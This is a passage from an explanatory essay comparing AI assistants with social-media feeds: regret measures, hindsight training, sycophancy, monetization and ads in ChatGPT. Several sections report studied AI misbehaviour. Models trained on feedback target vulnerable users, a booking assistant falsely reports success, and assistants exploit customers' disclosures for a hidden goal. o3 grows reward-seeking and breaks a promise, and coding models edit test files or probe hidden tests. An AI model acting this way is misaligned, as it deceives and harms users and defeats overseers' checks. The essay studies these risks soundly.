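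Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure alone is weak evidence of dependency, because 25% of people would fit this pattern by chance if wanting and liking were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative because participants were assigned to them at random. The warm versions produced about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people.

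A company that counted return visits would measure wanting but could miss the decline in liking. The choice of survey question also matters. Participants rated warm and cold versions as equally helpful, and this did not change over the month, so asking whether an answer helped may be less sensitive to warmth than asking whether it was engaging. Flattery can still raise helpfulness ratings, since people in the sycophancy experiments rated flattering advice higher for quality.

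### Training on hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for feedback only after people have seen the consequences of an assistant's advice. When someone rates advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence the guess. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

foresight value = Σₛ b(s | conversation) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) × U(s)

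Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how good the user's choice would be in that state, b is what the user believes after the conversation, and P is a separate estimate of the actual probabilities.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A purchase is worth 1 if the set has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and the actual chance that it does is 20%. The hindsight value of buying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the assistant's sales talk makes the customer 90% sure that the set has 8K, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training on immediate ratings would reward the sales talk.

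Liang and colleagues tested this with customers simulated by a language model. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products, while customers had to rely on what it told them. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have been suitable scored 0.8.

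Training the assistant on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their actual benefit below zero. In one example, the assistant said that two televisions had 8K when neither did. When customers learned how their purchase had turned out before rating the assistant, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Learning only part of the outcome also helped. In a study with real people, training on ratings given in hindsight again improved both measures.

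Waiting for real outcomes would slow training, so the method simulates them. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because the assistant can't change the simulator's predictions by misleading the user. But an assistant could still learn to recommend choices that the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicted that most people who quit their jobs end up happier, training would favor advice to quit. Predicting how a sister will react to a letter is much harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution.

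### A regret measure for assistants

A company could instead ask real users, once the consequences have had time to appear. It should invite a random sample that includes people who have stopped using the assistant, because some may have left out of regret. Ratings that users volunteer are a poor substitute. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people report fewer of them, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. A trend in the ratings can therefore reflect a change in who gives them.

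The questions and delays should depend on what the person used the assistant for.

| Use | Question | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any frequent use | How much time would you have liked to spend? | One week |
| A message the assistant drafted | Did you send it, and would you send it again? | A few days |
| A purchase or practical choice | Did you follow the advice, and would you follow it again? | Two to four weeks |
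| A major decision | Do you regret what you did, or something you didn't do? | Several months |

The company can compare answers to the first question with its logs, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. For the other questions, it needs to know whether the person acted on the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of participants who discussed a personal question with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice, although it didn't improve their well-being. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. Someone who ignored bad advice has nothing to regret, so the company should separate the answers of people who followed the advice from those of people who didn't.

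Many people will not reply to a follow-up survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, of whom only 37.1% answered a second survey about a year later. If 10% of the people who replied to a survey with that response rate expressed regret, the rate among everyone invited could be anywhere from 3.7%, if none of the others felt regret, to 66.6%, if all of them did.

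The company can narrow this range by giving more weight to groups that reply less often. Suppose it surveys 8,000 light users and 2,000 heavy users. Of the light users, 10% reply, and 5% of those express regret. Of the heavy users, 40% reply, and 20% of those express regret. Each group supplies 800 replies, so the unweighted regret rate is 12.5%. Weighting the groups by the number of people surveyed in each gives 8%.

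Weighting can't correct for differences the company doesn't know about, such as regretful people avoiding the survey. *Living with AI Companions* uses a Heckman correction, which models who replies together with what they say. The correction works best when some factor affects whether people reply but not how they feel. A company could create such a factor by offering a random half of the sample a larger payment. If that half replied more often and had a higher regret rate than the other half, people who were reluctant to reply probably had more regrets.

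The survey would also have to be large. To reliably detect a rise in regret from 8% to 9% between two versions of an assistant, a company would need about 12,200 replies for each version. If conversations in which users act against their values are as rare as Sharma and colleagues found among Claude users, 12,200 replies would include only about two of them. To study rare harms, the company would have to survey more people who had discussed personal subjects, then give their replies less weight in the overall figure.

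### Can an assistant influence regret?

An assistant can change how people feel about a decision afterward. Someone who breaks up with a partner on its advice may later ask it whether they did the right thing, and it may reassure them. If the company rewarded low regret in training, the assistant could get better at reassuring people without giving better advice. This risk is worth taking seriously because most users in the Claude study who acted on false beliefs kept believing them.

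If the company sent the survey by email, the assistant couldn't shape the answers as the person gave them, but it might already have changed the person's beliefs. A regret measure is therefore more reliable when users can check the outcome themselves, as with a faulty purchase or a lost evening. For delusions and family conflicts, the company would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as tests on cases where independent judges agree about the facts. It could also keep regret out of the training reward and use it only to compare finished versions of the assistant. That would reduce the pressure to manipulate regret, though repeatedly choosing the version with the lowest regret would bring some of that pressure back.

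### Bad luck and cautious advice

People may also regret good advice that turned out badly. If a medical treatment works for 80% of patients, a fifth of those who take it may wish they hadn't, even if it was the best choice. This makes regret a poor measure of whether the advice in any single conversation was good. The problem matters less when a company compares two large random groups, because both should have about the same share of bad luck.

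Even with randomization, aiming for low regret can favor excessive caution. Suppose a new job has a 60% chance of improving someone's life by 10 points and a 40% chance of worsening it by 2. On average, taking the job is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 points. But 40% of people who take it may regret it, while those who stay put may never learn what they missed. An assistant that minimized the share of people with regrets would advise everyone to stay.

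Asking people about missed opportunities would reveal only the ones they know about. The company should also ask how much better or worse things turned out, so that a few large gains can outweigh many small disappointments.

### The answer the user did not get

A person who is happy with an assistant's answer can't know whether another answer would have served them better. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, each participant used only one version of the chatbot. People with a warm version couldn't know that those with a cold one were growing to like it more. The researchers could see this because they assigned the versions at random and compared the groups.

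A company can do the same by sending its delayed survey to both groups in an A/B test. It could also return to some users weeks later, show them a second answer to their original question, and ask which they would rather have had. These users would know how their own choice had turned out but could only imagine the results of the other answer. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because people in each group experienced the results of the advice they got, but it shows only the average difference. If a new version spared 5% of users a bad decision and led a different 5% into one, the two groups could report the same amount of regret.

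## Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

Most of what companies know about drift and regret comes from products that sort other people's posts. Assistants differ from those products in several technical ways. Some of these differences make the history of feeds too pessimistic a guide to assistants, others make it too optimistic, and for some uses of assistants that history hardly applies.

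### Writing for one person

A feed can only show posts that somebody has already written, but an assistant can write a message that plays on someone's money worries, using what that person has just said.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training on ratings would teach a model to exploit this. A second language model played the users and rated each response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to make approved responses more likely. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage that 2% while still advising the others properly.

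Even a small group of vulnerable users can affect what a model learns. Suppose they make up 2% of users and approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of caution 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and of caution 60%. A model that cautions everyone gets approval 59.4% of the time. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users gets it 60.6% of the time, and no other mix of the two responses does better. Training can find this strategy if something in the conversation identifies the vulnerable users. Paid annotators usually reveal nothing about themselves, so a model trained on their ratings can't single out individuals in this way.

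The model that targeted 2% of users looked no different from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also mixed in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the benchmark scores, making the model look safer than it was.

No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Vulnerability may also be rarer among real users than in the simulations. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, and a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice. But in the simulations, the targeting showed little sign of fading as the vulnerable group shrank.

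More recent models can also use what people disclose against them. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote the option they would normally advise against. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With it, the model cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

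Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do it. Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of each disclosure by comparing each message with a near-identical one that said the opposite. Across nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points, and mentioning anxiety raised it by 6.7. Admitting to knowing little about the subject lowered it by 3.4. The results show that most of these models will exploit a customer's weakness when it serves a goal they have been given. But the models got that goal from an instruction, so the results don't show that training on user feedback would have the same effect.

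An assistant can also side with the user without any hidden goal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with claims that called for correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by 7 points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The users were invented and the questions were designed to elicit agreement, so the rates in ordinary use probably differ.

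How the software stores memories may also affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy when a memory system extracts notes from old chats than when the model simply reads those chats. One remedy it proposes is keeping the assistant's side of the conversation in memory. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, but found no increase in GPT 5.1 from adding context about the user.

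Personalization can therefore do more in personal conversations than it has done in feeds. This difference matters much less when someone wants a table reformatted, because a model can make little use of their fears or finances in that task.

### Traits that persist and spread

New ranking weights in a feed take effect immediately, but a new reward for an assistant has no effect until the company retrains the model. Training can also change behavior that nobody meant to change.

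In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, had the responses rewritten in a warmer tone, and trained five models on the results. The rewrites kept the same content, yet the models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user mentioned being sad, the gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points.

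Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to be colder, and those made about as many mistakes as before or fewer, so the warmth itself seems to have caused the errors. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. A company therefore has some reason to set tone through the prompt, which it can also edit quickly.

A written description of good behavior can also have side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, including supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, it wrote that the grader should reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposites. The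 gap was only 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and grew throughout training. However, the researchers had picked qualities likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones had mixed effects.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the general pattern in a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but training also made traits more common if they tended to accompany quality and rarer if they tended to accompany poor quality. An assistant could become more cheerful in the same way, even if no reward depended on cheerfulness.

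A model may also learn, more broadly, to work out what its grader rewards and produce it. The grader is the automated process that scores responses during training. As long as it rewards the behavior developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves identically to one that only pursues a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

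The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. Researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a task it could complete only by using that tool.

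| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers or an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict only between users and developers, the results changed comparatively little.

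The experiment covers one training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the one the public used. The grader was an automated program, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on thumbs-up ratings would create a similar dependence on users' approval.

If such a habit forms, correcting the reward may not be enough. A model that has learned to look for what its grader rewards could respond to the corrected reward by behaving well only when it predicts it will be graded, and the company might not see the other cases.

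The contrast between feeds and assistants has limits. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in only about a day, and the habits that a feed's old weights encouraged in users and creators can outlast those weights. Good traits can persist as well as bad ones. But a company can roll back only a problem it has noticed, and a side effect of training may appear in behavior very different from what the company was measuring. The history of feeds understates this risk for assistants.

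### Asking in words

The most hopeful argument against the comparison is that people tell an assistant what they want. *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025), an essay in the online publication Every, likens a feed to a waiter who brings cake to a customer who ordered an egg-white omelet but glanced at the cakes. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. Feeds rely on revealed preferences, but the essay argues that with AI, stated preferences come first.

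A student can ask an assistant for hints and forbid it to give the full solution, whereas few feeds let users make such a specific request. People can also put into words details that they would find tedious to enter on a form. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked people to describe in their own words which roles they would like. They used a language model to turn the descriptions into numerical values, then used those values to assign the roles.

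However, users' words determine only what goes into the model, and the company still decides what to train on. If it rewards responses that keep people talking, the model will learn to interpret requests in ways that do so, and its training will again favor revealed preferences. For example, a student who asked for hints might get smaller and smaller ones because that prolongs the conversation.

People can also state an impulse. The simulated users in the therapy experiment said plainly that they wanted to do something harmful, and the model learned to agree with those who liked hearing it. Of the two selves that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, the impulsive one can write to an assistant as well as scroll through a feed. People also don't always choose a better option when they have one. A reader pointed out in a comment on Every's essay that many people keep using social media although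 they know it makes them outraged and envious.

When people are asked to compare two responses, their answers are more reassuring than critics of human feedback might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the responses in three public collections of such comparisons, which developers use to train reward models. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

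| Collection | Who chose | All claims | False or unjustified moral and interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors comparing models on a public site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. This counts against the simple theory that human raters teach models to flatter. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, the raters most like an assistant's ordinary users, strongly favored agreement on moral and personal claims that deserved a challenge. The collections differ in their questions as well as their raters, so the raters may not explain the whole difference. The researchers examined the choices but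 did not train a model on them.

The record of feeds is too pessimistic a guide to how AI assistants will serve people who know what they need and can describe it. It is roughly accurate for someone who wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, because that person may be asking for the harmful response.

### Results that someone can check

A feed company has little besides people's reactions to judge a vacation photo by, because a photo can't be right or wrong. But many requests to an assistant produce results that someone can check, such as code or calculations. When a company trains an assistant on those checks, a response doesn't score higher for including a compliment or a last line that hints at more.

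The lessons about engagement mostly don't apply here, but the lesson about proxies does, because a test can be a poor proxy for what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming problems. The training rewarded solutions that passed the tests, regardless of how the model reached them, and both models learned to edit the test files.

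After learning to cheat, both models also shifted their coding style further toward the grader's supposed preference on short programming tasks. The shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the first model, a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for the second, Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models seem to have learned more than one specific behavior.

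Released models also cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some attempts, the model used its early submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

When a coding model learns to pass tests without solving the problem, the company training it has remedies that a feed company lacks. It can keep some tests secret, inspect how the model reached its answer, or run the program on new data. Users will also often notice if the code doesn't work, whereas it is much harder for a feed company to detect which videos people regret watching.

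The checks also have to resemble real use, because a company that runs only popular benchmarks can miss most of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did about as well as the originals on two popular benchmarks of general knowledge and math, with one exception among the smaller models. The harm appeared on other questions with known answers, and was clearer when the user seemed sad or stated a false belief.

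### Fewer creators and more privacy

Some of the worst effects of feeds, such as the arguments under divisive posts, came from people reacting to each other. An assistant's answer normally has one reader and no comment section, so other readers don't join in attacks, and rival writers don't study which replies did best. Predictions that assistants will cause the same competition for attention are therefore too pessimistic. However, outsiders can still try to influence assistants that read the web, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) warns.

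Users of an assistant can still affect one another through the model they share. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can lead a model to give everyone false information. Honest feedback can also shift a model if the model's users have similar views.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe how this might divide assistants along party lines. They cite an experiment in which Republicans chose Grok more often than Democrats did, and Democrats chose Claude more often. To test how such audiences could change a model, they trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The two models then gave different answers to new survey questions that divide the parties 12% to 41%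 of the time, depending on the type of model.

That split is far more extreme than the researchers claim for any real assistant, and they studied the full cycle, in which models drift apart and attract still more partisan users, only in a simulation. They also found a possible remedy. In a small model, drawing both models' feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%, though they ran each condition only once. The fix is simple, but it would be harder for competing companies because each would need feedback from people who don't use its product.

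Because chats are private, assistants are also harder for outsiders to study than feeds. Reporters could see the quarrels under a BuzzFeed post, and Milli and colleagues could audit Twitter with a browser extension. Outside researchers who study chats depend on what companies publish or users donate.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from only 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, found through a survey, a support group and journalists. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and about a fifth misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or affection. A company that judged conversations only by their length could have rated some of these among its best.

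Moore and colleagues chose logs that showed delusions, so they can't say how common such conversations are or whether the chatbots caused the delusions. Sharma and colleagues could estimate frequencies because some of them worked at Anthropic, but privacy rules limited them to one conversation at a time. Both methods could miss a belief that grew over three months of separate chats.

Outsiders may struggle even when they have the text. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognize when a sales pitch exploited something the customer had disclosed. The programs were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling whether the pitch came from the company's hidden instruction was harder. When the instruction also told the assistant to conceal its goal, programs trained only on openly pushy assistants did little better than chance. Training on several styles of instruction helped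 considerably.

Harm from an AI assistant spreads less readily between users than harm from a feed, but it can stay hidden for longer.

### When the assistant acts

Unlike a feed, an agent can act for the user, for example by booking a flight. It may work while the user is asleep, so the time a user spends with it is a poor measure of how well it did. The user's approval still matters, and the user may give it before knowing what the agent did.

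Williams and colleagues simulated this with a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. In training, the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In other cases, it suggested that the user might not want to travel after all, perhaps because of the weather.

The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped learning to lie about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them. This is harder to detect, because a traveler will discover a missing ticket by the time they reach the airport, while someone who stayed home on the assistant's advice may never learn that the tool failed.

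Højmark and colleagues tested a more serious action, falsifying regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences for the agent. As with the broken promises, beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early version of o3 and a large difference to the late one.

Actions also leave better evidence than attention does. The airline knows whether it issued a ticket, and the bank knows what the customer paid. A company could wait for these records before counting a task as a success, which would remove much of the incentive to lie about bookings. The records wouldn't show whether the trip was a good idea. They would also come too late to prevent an irreversible action, such as sending a message to an employer.

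Lessons about attention from feeds mostly don't apply to agents. Relying on quick approval, however, is riskier with agents than with feeds, because a mistaken thumbs-up can reward a false report or an unwanted purchase.

### Which uses resemble a feed

The comparison is most misleading when people treat every conversation as a bid for attention. Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula repaired can describe the goal and see whether the answer works. Once it does, they have no reason to stay, and an assistant that kept them there would be plainly worse. Differences between models also count against the idea that the technology makes feed-like behavior inevitable. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, while the Gemini models did so in 86% to 91% when the instruction was open about its aim. Some developers have evidently found ways to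 make their models resist pressures that affect other models.

The comparison is strongest where nothing outside the conversation shows whether a response was good. Someone talking to an AI companion has no way to test its replies, and someone who asks about a quarrel has usually told only one side of it. The company can then judge responses only by approval and return visits, the same signals that feeds use. Its assistant can do more with those signals than a feed could, because it can draw on what the person has confided and write whatever reply is most likely to please them. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that AI companies are also copying social media's methods of making money from attention, which would give them a financial reason to optimize for these signals.

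Most uses fall between a repaired formula and a companion.

| Use | Evidence that a response was good | How well the feed comparison fits |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, calculation, data work | Tests, or the user tries the result | Poorly, though models may cheat on the tests |
| Factual and medical questions | Known answers, which many users won't look up | Partly, since warmth can hide errors |
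| Shopping and travel advice | How the purchase or trip turns out | Partly, and better if the assistant has a hidden sales goal |
| Advice on relationships and moral conflicts | Mostly the user's approval | Well |
| Companionship and role-play | Approval and return visits | Very well |
| Tasks that an agent carries out | Records of what happened, if the company checks them | Poorly for attention, well for quick approval |

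People mix these uses. A programmer who asks why a test keeps failing may add that they are miserable and expect to lose their job. The question still has a checkable answer, but the message also contains the kind of disclosure that made warm models least reliable. If the software stores that disclosure, the model may also receive it with the next question.

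## Whether assistant companies share the incentives of feed companies

How a company earns money partly determines whether it trains its assistant to win approval and return visits. Social media companies mostly sell advertising, and an extra minute of scrolling lets them show more ads at almost no extra cost. Assistant companies pay to compute each response, but many of their users pay a flat fee or nothing.

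### What one more response is worth

A company's monthly profit from one user is roughly

profit = F + n × (p + a − c)

Here F is a flat subscription fee and n is the number of responses the user gets. For each response, p is the charge to the user, a is the average advertising revenue and c is the cost of computing it. The sum in brackets is the profit from one more response. On a feed, p is zero and a is much larger than c, so the company makes more profit the longer someone stays.

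Suppose each response costs an assistant company 2 cents, and subscribers pay $20 a month and see no ads. The company makes $14 a month from a subscriber who gets 300 responses and loses $10 on one who gets 1,500. A flat fee therefore gives the company a reason to finish each task in fewer messages, which is the opposite of a feed's incentive.

Businesses that build products on a model usually pay by the token. If the model's provider charges 3 cents for a response and 1 cent of that is profit, it may be tempted to make responses longer or to let an agent take unnecessary steps. But business customers see the bill and can move to another model, whereas people on a feed spend time, which they seldom track.

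If a response to a free user costs 2 cents to generate and brings in an average of 0.5 cents from ads, the company loses an average of 1.5 cents per response. It would then need another reason to keep free users, such as the chance that they will subscribe.

Falling costs change these results. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The table applies one year's fall to the example, assuming that the price per response falls at the same rate.

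| How the company earns money | Profit from one more response at a cost of 2 cents | Profit after a 13-fold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription, no ads | −2 cents | −0.15 cents |
| Charge per response | +1 cent | +0.08 cents |
| Ads worth 0.5 cents per response | −1.5 cents | +0.35 cents |

An extra response would cost the subscription company almost nothing and would become profitable on the ad-supported plan. At Epoch AI's rate, that change would take about six and a half months. A subscription company would then worry little about heavy use, and a company with an ad-supported assistant would have the same basic incentive as a feed company.

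However, Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of quality, while companies keep moving users to stronger models that reason for longer or work as agents. The average cost of a response can therefore fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, or even rise. It is probably lowest for companion apps, where replies are short and a small model may be good enough. Chai's chatbot, for example, had only 6 billion parameters in 2023. Long conversations are therefore probably cheapest to provide in companion apps, and it is also hardest to tell there whether they do any good.

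### Retention and the path to a subscription

A subscription company earns money only while people keep paying, so it also cares about their habits. Suppose it charges $20 a month and each response costs it 2 cents. A subscriber who gets 300 responses a month then yields a monthly profit of $14. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays for ten months and is worth $140. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises use to 400 responses and lowers cancellations to 8%. Monthly profit per subscriber drops to $12, but the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and is worth $150.

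After a 13-fold fall in cost, the same change would raise a subscriber's value from about $195 to $242, so the gain from a more habit-forming product would grow from $10 to $47. These sums are the same whether people stay because the assistant has become more useful or because a companion makes them feel guilty about leaving.

In an August 2025 post on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI argued that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe "for the long haul". This is plausible for someone who uses it at work and would notice if it stopped saving time, but less certain for someone who uses it mainly for reassurance.

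A free user's value to an assistant company lies mostly in the chance that they will subscribe. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models how this affects advertising. In the model, the company chooses whether to show an ad for each question. It does best by showing one only if the ad earns more than the company later loses from users leaving or not subscribing. Suppose an ad would earn 2 cents but lower the chance that the user ever subscribes by 0.1 percentage points. If a subscriber is worth $140, the ad costs an average of 14 cents in lost subscriptions, so the company should leave it out.

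In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but lost users and gained subscribers more slowly. Switching to ad-free responses later did not undo the damage. Competition strengthened the case for leaving ads out, because annoyed users could go elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues assumed that ads drive people away, so the simulations don't test whether they do. They also assumed that people who have seen many ads are more willing to subscribe, which, if true, means a company can profit from showing ads that people will pay to avoid.

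### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT now combines subscription and advertising revenue. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the company would test ads on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that users could turn off personalization. It also said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

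The test began in the US on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. During the test it showed no ads to people it believed were under 18, and none near subjects such as health or politics. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. That option fits the profit formula, since a free user without ads brings in no revenue to cover the cost of each response.

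OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual pace of $1 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the annual pace reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last.

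Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income. The company has projected about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, and even the holiday pace of ad revenue is less than a tenth of that. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's reach at 1.2 billion people a week. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in about $1.70 a year per weekly user, while a Go subscriber pays $96. For now, one more Go subscriber brings in as much revenue as showing ads to more than 50 average users.

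### How the ads work

OpenAI selects ads much as a feed selects posts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a system that turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings to find possible ads. A language model then nominates candidates, and the system checks them for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. An auction picks the final ad and sets its price. OpenAI runs the ad system separately from the one that writes the answer, so ChatGPT can reply even if the ad system fails.

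OpenAI's help page for advertisers describes its ad auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins and pays 2.0 / 0.8, or $2.50 per click. At that price, if one response in five carries an ad and people click 1% of ads, revenue averages 0.5 cents per response.

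By August, most ad campaigns on ChatGPT paid by the click or aimed for results such as sales, which makes its advertising more like a search engine's than a feed's. An evening of role-play may earn the company nothing, while three messages about which laptop to buy could earn it several dollars. A company paid this way gains little from keeping people talking, but it does gain if they bring their shopping questions to the assistant or if conversations turn toward things to buy.

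Other ad formats reward attention more directly. Advertisers can also pay each time an ad is displayed, and in October OpenAI introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. When advertisers pay per display, a user who asks for ten versions of a picture brings in more revenue than one who is satisfied with the first.

OpenAI generates answers in a system without ads, which prevents an advertiser from changing an individual reply. But if the company counts ad revenue in its A/B tests, that revenue could still affect which version of the model it releases. OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for helpfulness would rule this out, though outsiders can't see the tests.

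The promise matters because models are easy to steer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which an operator gently encouraged 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight, and most did so even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper's own defense, which gives it its title, is a short request from the user that defeated such recommendations in twelve models. Few users would think to make this request, especially if they didn't know that anyone was steering the advice.

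In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, and the test was less than two months old. In Google's long experiments, people took months to learn to ignore poor ads, so such an early result can't show how trust will change.

Ads might also lead people to tell an assistant less. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalization. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, but if users did share less, the assistant's advice would get worse.

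Ji and colleagues also question whether cheaper computing means more ads. In their mathematical model, a company without competitors chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. When computing gets cheaper, the company improves the service and shows fewer ads to people on partly ad-supported plans, because an ad does more harm when it interrupts something valuable. Total ad revenue can still rise, since a better assistant makes the remaining ads worth more. But the model doesn't let the company prolong conversations, so the result doesn't show that cheaper computing would leave engagement unchanged.

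In the model, a moderate limit on ads can help users more than a ban, because some advertising pays for service to people who would otherwise get none. But ads can also hurt subscribers to the best plan, who never see them. When ads make the middle plans worse, these subscribers have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service.

### Companies that chose differently

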